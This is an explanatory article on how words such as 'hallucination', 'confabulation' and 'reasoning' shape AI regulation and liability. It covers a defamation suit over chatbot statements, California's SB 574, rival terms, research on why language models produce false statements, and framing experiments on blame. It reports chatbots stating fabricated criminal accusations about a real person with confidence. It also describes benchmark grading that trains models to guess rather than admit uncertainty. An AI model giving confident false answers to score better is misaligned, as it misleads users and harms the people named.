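# How technical terms such as "hallucination" and "reasoning" shape AI regulation and liability

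## How a developer's word becomes a legal word

Companies that build AI systems describe them with words for human mental life. A chatbot "hallucinates", a newer model "reasons", and software "learns" from books and then works as an "autonomous" agent. Researchers adopted most of these terms as working labels, often before there was any product to sell. In the past few years the same words have appeared in statutes, regulators' guidance and court filings, where a word can determine what someone must do or who pays. Some lawyers and policy researchers think the wording helps companies escape blame, while others think it is harmless shorthand that courts can look past.

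A lawsuit in Delaware puts the two vocabularies next to each other. In October 2025 Robby Starbuck, an American conservative activist, sued Google over statements its chatbots had generated about him, among them that he had a criminal record and that several women had accused him of sexual assault. He alleges that the chatbots made all of it up, and Google does not contend that any of it is true. A Google spokesperson, quoted in ABA Journal's *Google's AI platforms spread 'radioactive lies' about conservative activist, suit says*, put most of the complaint down to "hallucinations" by Bard, an older chatbot, and added: "Hallucinations are a well-known issue for all LLMs". (An LLM is a large language model, the kind of program behind these chatbots.)

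Judge Meghan Adams of the Delaware Superior Court issued the first ruling in July 2026, refusing to dismiss *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC* (Adams, 2026). She considered whether anyone besides Starbuck had received the statements and what the people at Google responsible for them knew. Google's word "hallucination" played no part in that analysis, and a form of "hallucinate" appears only once in the opinion, where she describes an argument from a different case. The 22 statements Starbuck is suing over date from August to October 2025, which is hard to reconcile with the spokesperson's account of a Bard problem that Google had dealt with in 2023. Adams decided only that the case could proceed to evidence gathering. Starbuck has not yet proved anything, and Google assumed for the purposes of its motion that a chatbot's output can be defamatory.

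### How a language model produces a false sentence

A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to produce a likely continuation of a given text. It processes text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. The model computes the probability of each possible next token, the software picks one and adds it to the text, and the process repeats.

Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, compares two prompts. Given "The first person to walk on the Moon was", a model will probably continue with "Neil Armstrong". Given an unfinished sentence about where Frodo Baggins went after the ring was destroyed, it will probably continue with "the Shire". A reader knows that the first answer is a fact about the world and the second a fact about a novel. There is no such difference in what the model computes, because both are likely continuations.

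A language model produces false sentences by the same basic procedure as true ones. In human writing, a sentence that begins "His criminal record includes" nearly always goes on to name an offence. A model that continues the sentence in the usual way will name one too, whether or not the man has a record, because that procedure does not include checking a court register.

Shanahan, a researcher at Imperial College London, distinguishes this bare model from the product around it. A company can make the model more accurate by connecting it to a search engine or a database, or by training it further on human ratings of its answers. His claim that the model itself has no notion of truth or falsehood is more open to dispute. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites evidence that larger models have usable internal signals of their own uncertainty, and that their confidence on multiple-choice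 questions matches their accuracy reasonably well.

Even if such signals exist, the products go on generating confident falsehoods. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), researchers at OpenAI and Georgia Tech, give two reasons in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. First, some errors arise statistically during the first stage of training, because the model will produce both true and false statements where nothing in the data separates them. Second, these errors persist because of how developers grade models. Suppose a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a one-in-five chance of being right averages 0.2 points by guessing and zero by declining to answer, so developers who tune their models to do well on such tests train them to guess.

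These explanations matter for the law because they suggest that different people are responsible. *The System Hallucination Scale* also describes a mathematical proof, by Xu and colleagues, that no language model can be free of such errors on every possible input. If that were the only explanation, developers could be asked only to manage the problem and warn about it. But people choose the grading schemes, and they choose to train models on human ratings, which pushes the models toward agreeing with the user. All models make such errors, but that leaves open how many a particular company could have prevented.

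### From research paper to statute

"Hallucination" has gone about as far along the usual route as any of these terms. By March 2023 it was a section heading in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), which accompanied a major product launch. The report stated that GPT-4 did 19 percentage points better than its predecessor at avoiding one kind of hallucination and 29 points better at avoiding another. By then the word named something a company could measure and advertise. In a footnote, the report acknowledged that the framing "may suggest anthropomorphization", or lead readers to think of the machine as human-like, and that this could cause harm.

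Some researchers objected to the word "hallucination", but others kept using it. *The Troubling Emergence of Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2023) notes that Christopher Manning and Gary Marcus, two well-known AI researchers, wanted a different term. The paper keeps "hallucination" and introduces a "Hallucination Vulnerability Index", a score meant to let policymakers compare the risks of different models. The index thus offered policymakers the term along with a way to measure it.

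Attorneys then began filing briefs that cited court cases a chatbot had invented, and the legal press called the citations "hallucinated". JD Supra's *California Takes Significant Step Forward to Regulate the Use of AI* refers to hundreds of such incidents across the United States. It also says that California's SB 574 codifies guidance already issued by the State Bar, which licenses the state's attorneys. The governor signed the bill on September 30, 2026. The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 574* (2026), directs attorneys who use generative AI to take reasonable steps to correct "any erroneous or hallucinated output" in material they use.

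A word can enter a law in two ways, and SB 574 contains examples of both. One is through a definition clause, which fixes what a word means for the purposes of that law. SB 574 defines "generative artificial intelligence" as a system that can generate "derived synthetic content" emulating the structure and characteristics of its training data. The definition does not compare the technology to the human mind, although the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 574* (2026), an analysis written for legislators at an earlier stage of the bill, had introduced AI as the "mimicking of human intelligence".

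The other way is to leave the word to its ordinary meaning, as the legislature did with "hallucinated". If parties dispute the term, a judge will have to ask what people commonly understand by it, and that understanding comes largely from the industry and the press. Courts generally try to give each word in a statute some effect, so "hallucinated" ought to cover something that "erroneous" does not, perhaps a correct statement for which the tool had no source. The distinction may matter little in practice, since the same section requires attorneys to take reasonable steps to verify the output, whatever the mistakes are called.

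Some technical terms reach court through a pleading, the document in which a party sets out its claims, without first appearing in legislation. As Adams recounts, the plaintiff in *Walters v. OpenAI*, a 2025 Georgia defamation case, argued that OpenAI was culpable partly because it knew that its chatbot could hallucinate. He lost, but he had used the company's own term for the defect as part of his case against it.

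### The legal ideas involved

Much of the law on harm is based on fault, so the injured person has to show carelessness or intent. An attorney who files a brief without checking that the cases in it exist has been careless, and a court can punish that. Strict liability, which applies to many defective products, drops the requirement to show fault. If a heater has a manufacturing defect and burns down a house, its maker has to pay even if it took every reasonable precaution.

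Foreseeability depends on whether someone in the defendant's position should have expected this kind of harm, as a shopkeeper who leaves a spill on the floor should expect a customer to fall. Developers' own vocabulary can help establish it. A company that calls hallucinations a well-known issue makes them sound ordinary, but also concedes that it expected them. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* warned that hallucinations can become more dangerous as models become more truthful, because users come to trust a system that is usually right. A plaintiff could cite that warning as strong evidence that the developer foresaw misplaced trust.

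Defamation is the wrong of damaging someone's reputation with a false statement. Under Delaware law, as Adams sets it out, the statement must be defamatory, refer to the plaintiff, reach a third party who would understand its defamatory character, and cause injury. Reaching a third party is called "publication", and one recipient can be enough. A public figure in the United States must also prove "actual malice", meaning that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. When the defendant is a company, the particular people responsible for the publication must have had that state of mind. These rules fit a newspaper easily, because people write and approve its articles. Bloomberg Law's *When AI Prompts Are Evidence, Should Old Rules Apply?* (2025), discussing Starbuck's earlier suit against Meta, observes that a chatbot's text "feels authored, although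 no human wrote it".

A disclaimer is a notice meant to limit responsibility, such as a line on the chat page warning that answers may be wrong. Google argued that its disclaimers meant no reasonable reader would rely on the output. Adams declined to weigh this argument until there is evidence of which notice appeared to which users.

If human-like wording does shift blame, it probably does so mainly where liability depends on fault. Someone deciding whether a company was careless might be swayed by the impression that the machine acted on its own. That impression should matter less under strict liability, where the question is whether the product was defective.

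### Does the wording move the blame?

*Anthropomorphic AI terms create gaps in accountability*, a May 2026 commentary from the Washington research institute Brookings, makes the policy case that anthropomorphic language, which describes a machine as if it had human thoughts, perceptions or intentions, weakens accountability. Its main example is the phrase "AI makes a decision", which can blur the difference between software generating an output and a person or institution choosing to act on it. When a benefits office uses a scoring program, the program produces a number, but people at the office choose the program, set the cut-off and refuse the claim. A rule that refers to "the AI's decision" makes it harder to see which of them has to answer for the refusal.

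Brookings also objects, more practically, that words like "see" or "recognise" do not specify what a regulator should test. A purchasing contract that requires a system to "see an apple" is less useful than one that specifies the image conditions and the acceptable error rate. "Hallucination" has a similar problem because it covers failures with different causes, such as missing source material, an unclear prompt or tampered training data. Brookings proposes writing laws with verbs like "classify", "score" and "rank", keeping "decide" for people and institutions, and naming the company responsible for each duty.

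Most of this concerns what wording *can* do, and the commentary narrows it further. It concedes that human-like phrasing may be harmless in everyday conversation, and that many state laws already name who must test and monitor these systems. SB 574 is one such law. It uses the word "hallucinated" but places the duty on the attorney.

A sharper version comes from the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an American advocacy group. In *A New Year's Resolution for Everyone*, Williams and Tobin-Miyaji (2026) call such language a convenient tactic for companies that want legal and ethical distance from the harm their products do. They would have people say "The chatbot produced inconsistent outputs" instead of "The chatbot changed its mind", and they want the law to treat chatbots as products, with developers liable for the injuries they cause. They also argue that AI is much less capable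 than its makers advertise, but their argument about blame does not depend on this, since a chatbot can be a product however capable it is.

In *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, McDermott (1976) criticized fellow AI researchers for "wishful mnemonics", the habit of giving a piece of code a flattering name such as UNDERSTAND or GOAL and then believing the name. He warned that such a programmer "may mislead a lot of people, most prominently himself" (quoted by the researcher Melanie Mitchell and reproduced in *wishful mnemonics*, 2023). He suggested renaming the routine G0034 to see whether anyone still found it impressive. *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research* (2025) similarly argues that, in current work, assuming models are human-like affects how researchers assign fault and intention to what a model does.

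McDermott was worried about self-deception in the laboratory, not about courts, but his test applies here too. If G0034 replaces "hallucinated" in the California statute, the attorney's duty barely changes. If "false statements" replaces "hallucinations" in the Google spokesperson's remark, it becomes an acknowledgement that false statements are a well-known issue for all such products, which is much less reassuring. So the choice of word seems to matter more in the press statement than in the statute. It also changed how ordinary people apportioned blame in an experiment by Petersen and Almor, cited in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026).

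Some people think the concern about these terms is overblown because they are only figures of speech. Shanahan points out that people say a phone thinks it is in the car park, and that this does no harm because nobody takes the phrase seriously enough to try to reason with the phone. He accepts similar language about language models as long as everyone understands it as shorthand, though he thinks that gets harder as the systems become more convincing. Other philosophers defend the metaphors outright. *Hallucinating with AI* (2025) reports Gunkel and Coghlan's argument that critics who would rather call false output "bullshit" are still using human-like language, and that "hallucinate" and "confabulate" are the better metaphors.

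Lawyers can add that the law has long redefined words for minds and persons to suit its purposes. "Actual malice" does not mean hatred. A corporation is a legal person, though nobody thinks it has feelings, and Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) reports that Delaware officials have proposed extending corporate personhood to firms that run autonomously. On this view, "hallucinated" is no more dangerous than "malice" once a statute or a line of cases has defined it.

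That is a good answer wherever someone has defined the term. Until then, a human-like reading of a chatbot can work against the company, as it has so far in Starbuck's case against Google. He alleges that Google's chatbot "admitted" to a bias engineered against him. Williams and Tobin-Miyaji would give that no weight, because a chatbot asked to explain itself produces text that resembles an explanation, with no insight behind it. Adams would not rule out, this early in the case, that the chatbot "can review and understand its own programming", and she let the alleged admission count toward actual malice. Delaware requires only that an allegation be possible at this stage, so the point may not survive the evidence.

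## Where "hallucination" came from and why critics want another word

In 2000 Simon Baker and Takeo Kanade published "Hallucinating Faces". Their program was designed to turn a small, blurry photograph of a face into a sharper one by inventing pixels the camera had not recorded. Maleki, Padmanabhan and Dutta (2024), in *AI Hallucinations*, count this among the early uses of the word in AI and note that computer-vision researchers of the time saw hallucination as an asset.

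The added pixels showed the kind of detail that faces usually have, whether or not this face had it. A language model does something similar when it completes "His criminal record includes". Someone restoring a family photograph may be happy with a plausible eyebrow, but a police officer trying to identify a suspect should not be. Whether invented content is a feature or a defect has therefore depended from the start on what users expect from the program.

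Later researchers used the word for errors, such as when captioning software described objects that were not in the picture. In 2017 Koehn and Knowles described machine translation output that was often fluent but had nothing to do with the sentence being translated. Researchers working on automatic summaries called content "hallucinated" if it did not match the source document.

In translation and summarisation, a hallucination was a mismatch between two texts, and anyone who had both could check for one. OpenAI's GPT-4 report still used the word roughly this way in 2023, defining it as content that is "nonsensical or untruthful in relation to certain sources" (quoted in Pantsar and Fabry 2024, *How Not to Talk about Chatbot Mistakes*). In September 2025, Kalai and colleagues defined hallucinations on OpenAI's website as "plausible but false statements generated by language models". This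 definition doesn't mention sources, so applying it means checking the statement against the world. If a chatbot summarises an article and adds a correct date that the article doesn't contain, it has arguably hallucinated in the older sense but not the newer one. A court reading California's phrase "erroneous or hallucinated output" could have to choose between the two meanings.

The word spread beyond computer science with ChatGPT, which OpenAI released on November 30, 2022. Maleki and colleagues found hardly any definitions of AI hallucination in other fields before that date. A year later, Dictionary.com named "hallucinate" its word of 2023 and reported a 46 percent rise in searches for it. Some writers soon lost track of the word's earlier history. AuntMinnie, a radiology news site, repeats the claim that the chatbot sense began with a New York Times article by Kevin Roose in February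 2023, about six years after the translation research. *Do Large Language Models Hallucinate Electric Fata Morganas?* (2026) credits computer vision but describes the original hallucinations as distorted or fabricated images, so it also leaves out the useful sense.

### A word with 333 definitions

Maleki and colleagues searched 14 databases for work published between January 2013 and the start of October 2023 and found no shared definition of AI hallucination. Of the 3,753 records they retrieved, 333 defined the term for language models, either in their own words or by borrowing from another paper. Even within machine translation, one group described hallucinated text as "fluent but irrelevant", another as "fluent but inadequate" and a third as "abnormal and unrelated". Descriptions in other fields ranged from "fictional" to "nonsensical". An invented court case is fictional but not nonsensical,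 so it would count as a hallucination under some of these definitions and not others.

The review acknowledges that its search was uneven. Google Scholar returned 17,000 records, too many to read, and requiring exact phrases cut them to 89. The figure of 333 is the number of papers that give a definition, and many of those definitions overlap. The reviewers condensed the definitions by field using ChatGPT 3.5, which is itself prone to hallucination. These problems do little to weaken the main finding, since a handful of incompatible definitions would be enough to establish it. *On Hallucinations in Artificial Intelligence–Generated Content for Nuclear Medicine Imaging* (2026) still describes the definitions as inconsistent and in some cases contradictory.

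In court, a party who wanted a judge to read "hallucinated" as a term of art would have trouble showing that the trade has agreed on a special meaning for the word.

### Rival words and whom they blame

Hicks, Humphries and Slater (2024), in *ChatGPT is bullshit*, propose the word "bullshit" instead, in a technical sense taken from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt. Frankfurt's bullshitter does not care what the truth is, unlike a liar, who wants to hide it. In Scientific American's *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes*, they contrast a chatbot with Macbeth, whose eyes normally connect him to the world but fail him when he sees a dagger that is not there. They argue that a chatbot has no such connection, because its software produces humanlike text without checking whether the text is true. On their view, it is bullshitting even when its output happens to be correct.

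One of their objections to "hallucination" is that if people treat the program as an agent, they may stop blaming its programmers and users. Their introduction, which the blog post *Headline of the Day* (2024) reproduces, explains hallucinating as "blamelessly" uttering falsehoods because of misleading input. Readers who think of a chatbot this way may also see it as an innocent victim of bad information.

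"Bullshit" lacks the innocence that "hallucination" implies, and it resembles the reckless disregard for the truth that counts as actual malice in American defamation law. But that test concerns people at the company, and a program that cannot care about truth cannot be reckless about it. Hicks and colleagues partly recognise this when they distinguish "soft" bullshit, which involves no intention to mislead readers about the speaker's aims, from "hard" bullshit, which does involve one. They are confident that ChatGPT produces the soft kind. They argue more tentatively that it also produces the hard kind, because they think it is designed to make readers believe that a being with beliefs wrote the text.

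Pantsar and Fabry reply that there is no evidence that OpenAI's developers intended this, and that the argument is now about the chatbot's makers rather than the chatbot. That seems right as a criticism of a theory about chatbots, but the makers matter more to a court, since it can order them to pay damages. A bigger difficulty for lawyers is that "bullshit" covers true and false output alike, so a statute that banned it would still need the word "false" to identify the sentence that hurt somebody.

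"Confabulation" comes from the study of memory disorders, where it means filling a gap in memory with a false recollection that the patient sincerely believes. Carl Bergstrom and C. Brandon Ogbunu, who made an earlier case for "bullshit" in Undark (2023), thought "confabulation" preferable among psychiatric terms. The journalist Benj Edwards argued for it in Ars Technica the same year because chatbots fill gaps with plausible words, and NIST, the US standards agency, later adopted it. *Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?* applies "confabulation" to text chatbots but argues that "hallucination" better fits speech-to-text software such as Whisper, which at least starts from a sound.

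"Confabulation" probably describes the mechanism better than "hallucination" does, because it doesn't imply that the program received misleading input. But it still makes the error sound blameless. In Edwards's definition, a person who confabulates has no intention of deceiving anyone, so the term favors companies whose products make mistakes.

According to the nuclear medicine report, Farquhar and colleagues use "confabulation" more narrowly, for answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that the answer changes when someone asks the model the same question again. An answer that is wrong in the same way every time is a systematic error and may have a different cause. This definition is much more useful in a dispute about fault because it comes with a test, and a lawyer can ask whether the company ran it.

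Maleki and colleagues favour "fabrication", along with "stochastic parroting" (repeating patterns from the training data without understanding them) and "hasty generalization". They say "fabrication" covers many of the same cases as "hallucination" without the negative connotations. But "fabrication" has negative connotations too, because in ordinary English people fabricate alibis and evidence deliberately. "The chatbot fabricated a criminal record" therefore sounds like an accusation against the chatbot. "The answer contained a fabricated criminal record" describes the text and leaves open who should be held responsible, which is roughly what a legal rule needs.

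The Fata Morgana in the title of the 2026 paper is a mirage that makes distant ships and coastlines seem to float above the horizon. Bending light causes a mirage, and a camera can record it, so the mistake begins when a traveller takes the shimmer for water. Calling a chatbot's false output a "mirage" would therefore attribute the error to the reader who believed it, which would suit a company that relies on the disclaimer under its chat window. The word would fit badly in a case like Starbuck's, where the person complaining never believed the output.

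### The psychiatrists' objection

Some critics worry more about patients than about AI companies. In the journal Schizophrenia Bulletin, Søren Østergaard, a professor of clinical medicine, and Kristoffer Nielbo, who directs a humanities computing centre in Denmark, argue that the metaphor is imprecise and potentially stigmatizing, according to the Center for Humanities Computing's *New article in Schizophrenia Bulletin*. As Maleki and colleagues summarise the argument, a hallucination is a perception without a stimulus, whereas AI systems have no sensory perception and their errors come from data and prompts. Using the word for a software defect also ties a symptom of schizophrenia to something everyone wants to eliminate. Østergaard and Nielbo would rather name the specific error, such as a "non sequitur" when the answer does not follow from the input.

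*A Call to Address AI "Hallucinations"* (Hatem, Simmons and Thornton, 2023), written from a psychiatry department in Florida, makes a similar case and proposes "AI misinformation" instead. That term has a drawback in discussions of liability, because many people associate misinformation with somebody spreading it. The stigma objection also applies to "confabulation", which doctors use for a symptom in some patients with dementia, and to "delusion", another candidate in the 2024 review.

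How much the usage harms patients is an empirical question that the argument from association cannot settle. That argument still gives legislatures a reason to prefer another word, even if "hallucination" has no effect on blame. A drafter can write "false or unsupported output" instead without disadvantaging anyone.

### Is any metaphor from the mind good enough?

Pantsar and Fabry, both philosophers, think that critics keep replacing one bad metaphor with another. They draw on George Lakoff and Mark Johnson's theory that a metaphor helps people understand something unfamiliar by mapping a familiar thing onto it. "I'm a little rusty today" works because people know what happens to neglected machines. A metaphor can fail because the two things are too different, as in "Snakes are just big worms," which leaves out that some snakes can kill. It can also fail because it is unclear which parts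 of the two things correspond, or because the supposedly familiar thing is itself poorly understood.

These critics object to "hallucination" partly because researchers disagree about what human hallucinations are and how to classify them. They also argue that only a being with conscious perception can hallucinate, and that there is no evidence chatbots have it. Moreover, a hallucination is an error of perception, while a chatbot's mistakes occur in producing language. They find "confabulation" little better, because a chatbot has no personal past to misremember. The version of their paper published in Synthese in 2026 concentrates on hallucinating and bullshitting. They prefer dull words such as "inaccurate" and "wrong", and ask what anyone would lose by using them.

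Requiring a technical metaphor to resemble its source sets a high bar. Once everybody has learned what a metaphor refers to, the lack of resemblance matters much less. A computer virus infects no cells, for example, but people accept the name. Pantsar and Fabry answer that people do not all take "ChatGPT hallucinates" as a metaphor, and that many will form beliefs about chatbots that they would never form about a thermostat. That may well be true, but philosophical analysis of the word cannot establish what readers believe.

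They also suspect an economic motive, though they give no evidence of anyone's intentions. They suggest that companies may use "hallucination" as "kind of a sleight of hand" to hide a weakness in the product. Their own description drops the metaphor, but it is in some ways kinder to the companies and comes close to the industry's position. They think factual mistakes are bound to happen in a system that works by detecting general patterns, prefer to call them "issues" rather than errors, and consider users partly responsible for dealing with them.

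LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni (2026), in *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse*, give a more developed account of what a company might gain. Polysemy means that a word has several related meanings. They call it strategic when a speaker benefits from more than one of them at once. Their political example is George W. Bush, who would cite the Dred Scott case, a notorious pro-slavery ruling, as a wrong Supreme Court decision. He was hinting, without saying so on the record, that he would be willing to see *Roe v. Wade* overturned.

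Some critics of AI terminology use the word "glosslighting" for a practice in which a speaker uses a familiar word in a narrow technical sense, the audience takes it in the familiar sense, and the speaker can retreat to the technical one if challenged. They cite the headline "Anthropic CEO claims AI models hallucinate less than humans" as an example. The comparison is interesting only if people and models do the same sort of thing, but a speaker can answer objections by saying that the word just means a kind of statistical error.

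LaCroix and colleagues count a use of a term as strategic if its effects are foreseeable and institutions reward it, even if nobody planned it. This makes the charge easier to prove but less damaging, because a sincere researcher can be guilty of it. Their passage on "hallucination" relies on headlines, which are written by journalists, not AI developers. Stronger evidence would be a documented case of a company using the human meaning to its advantage in public and disowning it once sued. Switching meanings would also weaken the company's defense. In its technical sense, the word means false output of a kind that developers know their systems generate, so a defendant who insists on that sense has described a known defect.

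### The case for keeping the word

The most direct defence of "hallucination" comes from a KMWorld column, *On Chat AI and BS*. It argues that a driver who panics at a deer that is not in the road is not bullshitting, because the driver believes the deer is there. A hallucination is an experience that seems accurate but is not, and the columnist thinks this describes chat AI better than indifference to truth does. The column adds that every word a language model produces is a hallucination and that most happen to be true, as if someone in a desert kept hallucinating oases where there sometimes were oases.

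Hicks and colleagues say almost the same thing about bullshit. The two sides agree about the mechanism but disagree about what kind of person it resembles. Glassner, in *Chatbots Hallucinate Everything, Always*, accepts "hallucination" as a narrowly defined technical term but objects to its use in the press and in marketing, where it suggests that chatbots make things up only sometimes.

There are also practical reasons to keep "hallucination". Researchers have built tests, surveys and a large literature around the word, and the public now knows it. Most readers have some idea what a warning that a chatbot "may hallucinate" means, but many would have to look up "confabulate". Any replacement would also lack an agreed definition. "Confabulation", for example, already has a broad sense and Farquhar's narrow one.

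These are decent reasons to keep the word in research papers and newspapers. They are weaker for a statute, where a definition clause can set the meaning of whatever word the drafter picks. The choice of word also does not settle whether anyone could have prevented the error. The most useful analysis of that question comes from OpenAI's researchers.

### Why some errors follow from the statistics

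In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai and colleagues keep the word but note that the phenomenon "differs fundamentally from the human perceptual experience". Their analysis starts with pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to imitate a huge body of text. They assume that every statement in the text is true, which rules out mistakes in it as the cause, and show that the model will still produce false statements.

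The argument replaces a hard task, writing true statements, with an easier one, recognising them. Suppose somebody mixes true statements with random false ones, half and half, and asks a program to label each as valid or invalid. Any language model can do this job, because one can simply count a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above a set threshold. The theorem connects the two tasks:

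rate of false output ≥ 2 × rate of labelling mistakes − (valid answers ÷ false answers) − calibration gap

If the model would mislabel 10 percent of the mixture, it will therefore produce false statements at a rate of at least about 20 percent, minus two corrections. The first is tiny whenever there are many more ways to be wrong than right. The second measures how far the model's probabilities depart from those in its training text. Pretraining keeps this gap small because it pushes models toward a weak form of calibration, the property a weather forecaster has if it rains on about 30 percent of the days given a 30 percent chance.

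Language models seldom misspell words because spelling follows patterns, which let them learn to tell correct spellings from incorrect ones, but birthdays follow no pattern. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese language model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it answered March 7 (or July 3, depending on how one reads "03-07"), June 15 and January 1, all of which are wrong because Kalai's birthday is in autumn.

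Suppose that 20 percent of the birthday statements in the training text concern people whose birthday appears there exactly once. An estimate that goes back to Alan Turing uses the share of items seen only once to predict how often the next item will be new. So if the model produces 1,000 more birthday statements in the same proportions, about 200 will concern people whose birthdays it never encountered. If it guesses among 365 dates for each, it will get fewer than one of the 200 right on average, which leaves about 199 false birthdays, or 20 percent of the total. The model gets Einstein's birthday right because the date appears many times in the training text.

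The exact theorem also subtracts a term that shrinks as the amount of training data grows. For a perfectly calibrated model trained on 100 million examples about birthdays, the guaranteed minimum error rate would be about 18 percent instead of 20 percent. With a million examples, it would be about 8 percent. The rule that 20 percent one-off facts means 20 percent errors therefore holds only for very large collections of text.

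Facts that appear only once in the training data do not explain every hallucination. In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3" when asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, which has one. Models process text as tokens, which makes counting letters hard, but DeepSeek's reasoning model, which writes out intermediate steps, got the answer by spelling the word. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the peer-reviewed version of the work, acknowledges that the notorious problem of invented references to books and articles is a puzzle for the one-off theory. The details of publications are repeated in many places, so models should get them right. The paper suggests that neural networks are worse than databases at storing titles. The same may be true of the court cases that chatbots have invented for lawyers. If so, the fault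 lies in using the wrong tool to store citations, and a developer can connect a better one.

### Why the errors survive further training

After pretraining, developers train the model further, partly to remove false output, but they evaluate it with tests that reward guessing. Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models, and found that nine marked answers as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". Under that marking, guessing an unknown birthday, with a one-in-365 chance of being right, scores better on average than declining to answer.

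Two OpenAI models show the effect on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The last row is calculated from the other figures, assuming that a wrong answer loses as many points as a right one gains.

| Result on SimpleQA | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Declined to answer | 52% | 1% |
| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| Right minus wrong | −4 | −51 |

The older o4-mini wins by two points on a leaderboard that ranks models by right answers, even though it gives nearly three times as many wrong answers. In the last row, both models score lower than a program that answered "I don't know" to every question, which would score zero.

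Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty for a wrong answer in the question itself. If a wrong answer loses three points and a right one earns one, answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above 75 percent. With a nine-point penalty, the threshold is 90 percent. The 2026 paper tested this on four leading models of late 2025, together with a simple precaution. Software ran each question through the model twice, had the model compare its two answers, and returned "I don't know" if they disagreed. Under ordinary marking, the precaution lowered the scores of all four models. GPT-5, for example, dropped from 49 percent right to 42 percent, although the paper's penalty scores imply that its wrong answers also fell, from about 44 percent to 14 percent. When the questions stated the marking scheme, the precaution improved the scores of all four models at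 every penalty level.

Training can produce a similar result. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility* (2026) describes rewarding models for saying "I don't know" during training, which significantly reduced wrong answers without severely hurting performance, particularly in larger models.

### What "unavoidable" is worth as an excuse

The statistical part of this work gives defendants little support for arguing that hallucinations are unavoidable. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, an earlier paper by Kalai and Vempala, shows only that a model must produce false statements if it reproduces the probabilities of its training text, and a company need not sell such a model unchanged. In the 2025 paper, Kalai and colleagues say that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models, which have had no training beyond pretraining. As a counterexample they describe a program with a fixed list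 of questions and answers and a calculator, which replies "I don't know" to everything else. It would be a poor chatbot, but it would never hallucinate. The proof by Xu and colleagues that no model can be right on every possible input does not help defendants much either, because a model that cannot answer correctly can still decline to answer.

Even if all language models hallucinate, a company might still have been able to prevent a particular error. In a negligence case, where the question is whether the company took reasonable care, the plaintiff can now point to a precaution that OpenAI's researchers tested. The plaintiff can also cite OpenAI's published guidance for its models, which ranks admitting uncertainty above giving confident information that may be wrong. If a court treats the chatbot as a product, a plaintiff in many American states would have to show that a safer design was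 feasible, and a model trained to decline more often is an obvious candidate.

Defendants have serious replies. A chatbot that declined half of all questions would lose its users to one that did not, and answers that are only probably right are still useful. Asking twice and comparing the answers also takes roughly three times as many runs of the model. Nor does the research show where the threshold for answering should be. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that the harm from an error depends on the setting, and that a made-up acronym matters less than a made-up weight limit for a lift. But negligence law already requires more care where the possible harm is greater, so a developer does not need one threshold for everything, and a statement that a named person has a criminal record calls for a level of care close to that for the lift's weight limit.

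Causation is the harder problem for a plaintiff. A lower average error rate does not prove that the precaution would have stopped a particular false sentence. The check compares two answers, so it would probably catch an accusation that appears in one reply out of ten, but would miss one that appears in every reply. Asking the same version of the model the original question a few dozen times would help show how often the accusation appears, if the company has kept that version.

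## What experiments show about wording, blame and trust

Hicks and colleagues raised their worry about shifting blame in a Scientific American opinion piece that presented no data. The worry is a prediction about readers, and psychologists test such predictions with framing experiments, in which groups read the same facts in different words and researchers compare their judgements. Because people are assigned to the groups at random, a clear difference between the groups probably comes from the wording.

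Fausey and Boroditsky had people read one of two accounts of a small fire. In one, Mrs. Smith reached for a napkin, "toppled the candle and ignited the whole tablecloth". In the other, she reached for the napkin, the candle toppled and the tablecloth ignited. Readers could easily infer from either account that she had caused the fire, but those who read the first blamed her more and held her liable for more money. Another team repeated the experiment in 2022 and got the same result. So wording can affect how much people think a person owes, though these experiments did not test AI systems.

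### The case of Dr. AI

Petersen and Almor (2025), in *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators*, applied the idea to a story about "Dr. A.I.", a medical chatbot made by a company called Health A.I. In the agent version, the program "made an error when it recommended a dangerous home cure" for a cold. In the instrument version, the company created the program, and a recommendation for the same cure "was generated by Dr A.I." By the end of both versions, several people are in hospital, one person has died and a lawsuit is being prepared.

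Petersen and Almor recruited 157 students at the University of South Carolina and kept the 122 who finished and could recall the story. Each student rated the responsibility of the AI, the company and the patients separately, from 1 to 100. The students also rated their own experience with AI, and half put it at 10 or lower.

The average ratings barely differ, and the company actually comes out slightly worse in the agent version:

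| Average responsibility, 1 to 100 | Agent version | Instrument version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Company | 72.1 | 69.3 |
| AI | 49.9 | 49.1 |
| Patients | 42.8 | 42.1 |

Petersen and Almor caution against relying on averages, because many students chose 0, 50 or 100. They used a statistical model for ordered ratings that included each student's AI experience. In that model, students with little experience blamed the AI more in the agent version, but students with more experience did not. The p-value was 0.032, which means a pattern at least this strong would turn up about 3 times in 100 if wording made no difference.

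Petersen and Almor also conclude that every group blamed the company less in the agent version, and that this effect was stronger among the more experienced students. This is the result that matters for the law, but it is hard to reconcile with their statistics. The term for wording and the term for how its effect changes with experience have opposite signs. In a model like this, that means the effect weakens as experience rises, and may reverse, so it cannot both hold for every group and grow with experience. If they coded this model in the same way as the one for the AI, the inexperienced students blamed the company more when the program was the agent, which would also fit the averages.

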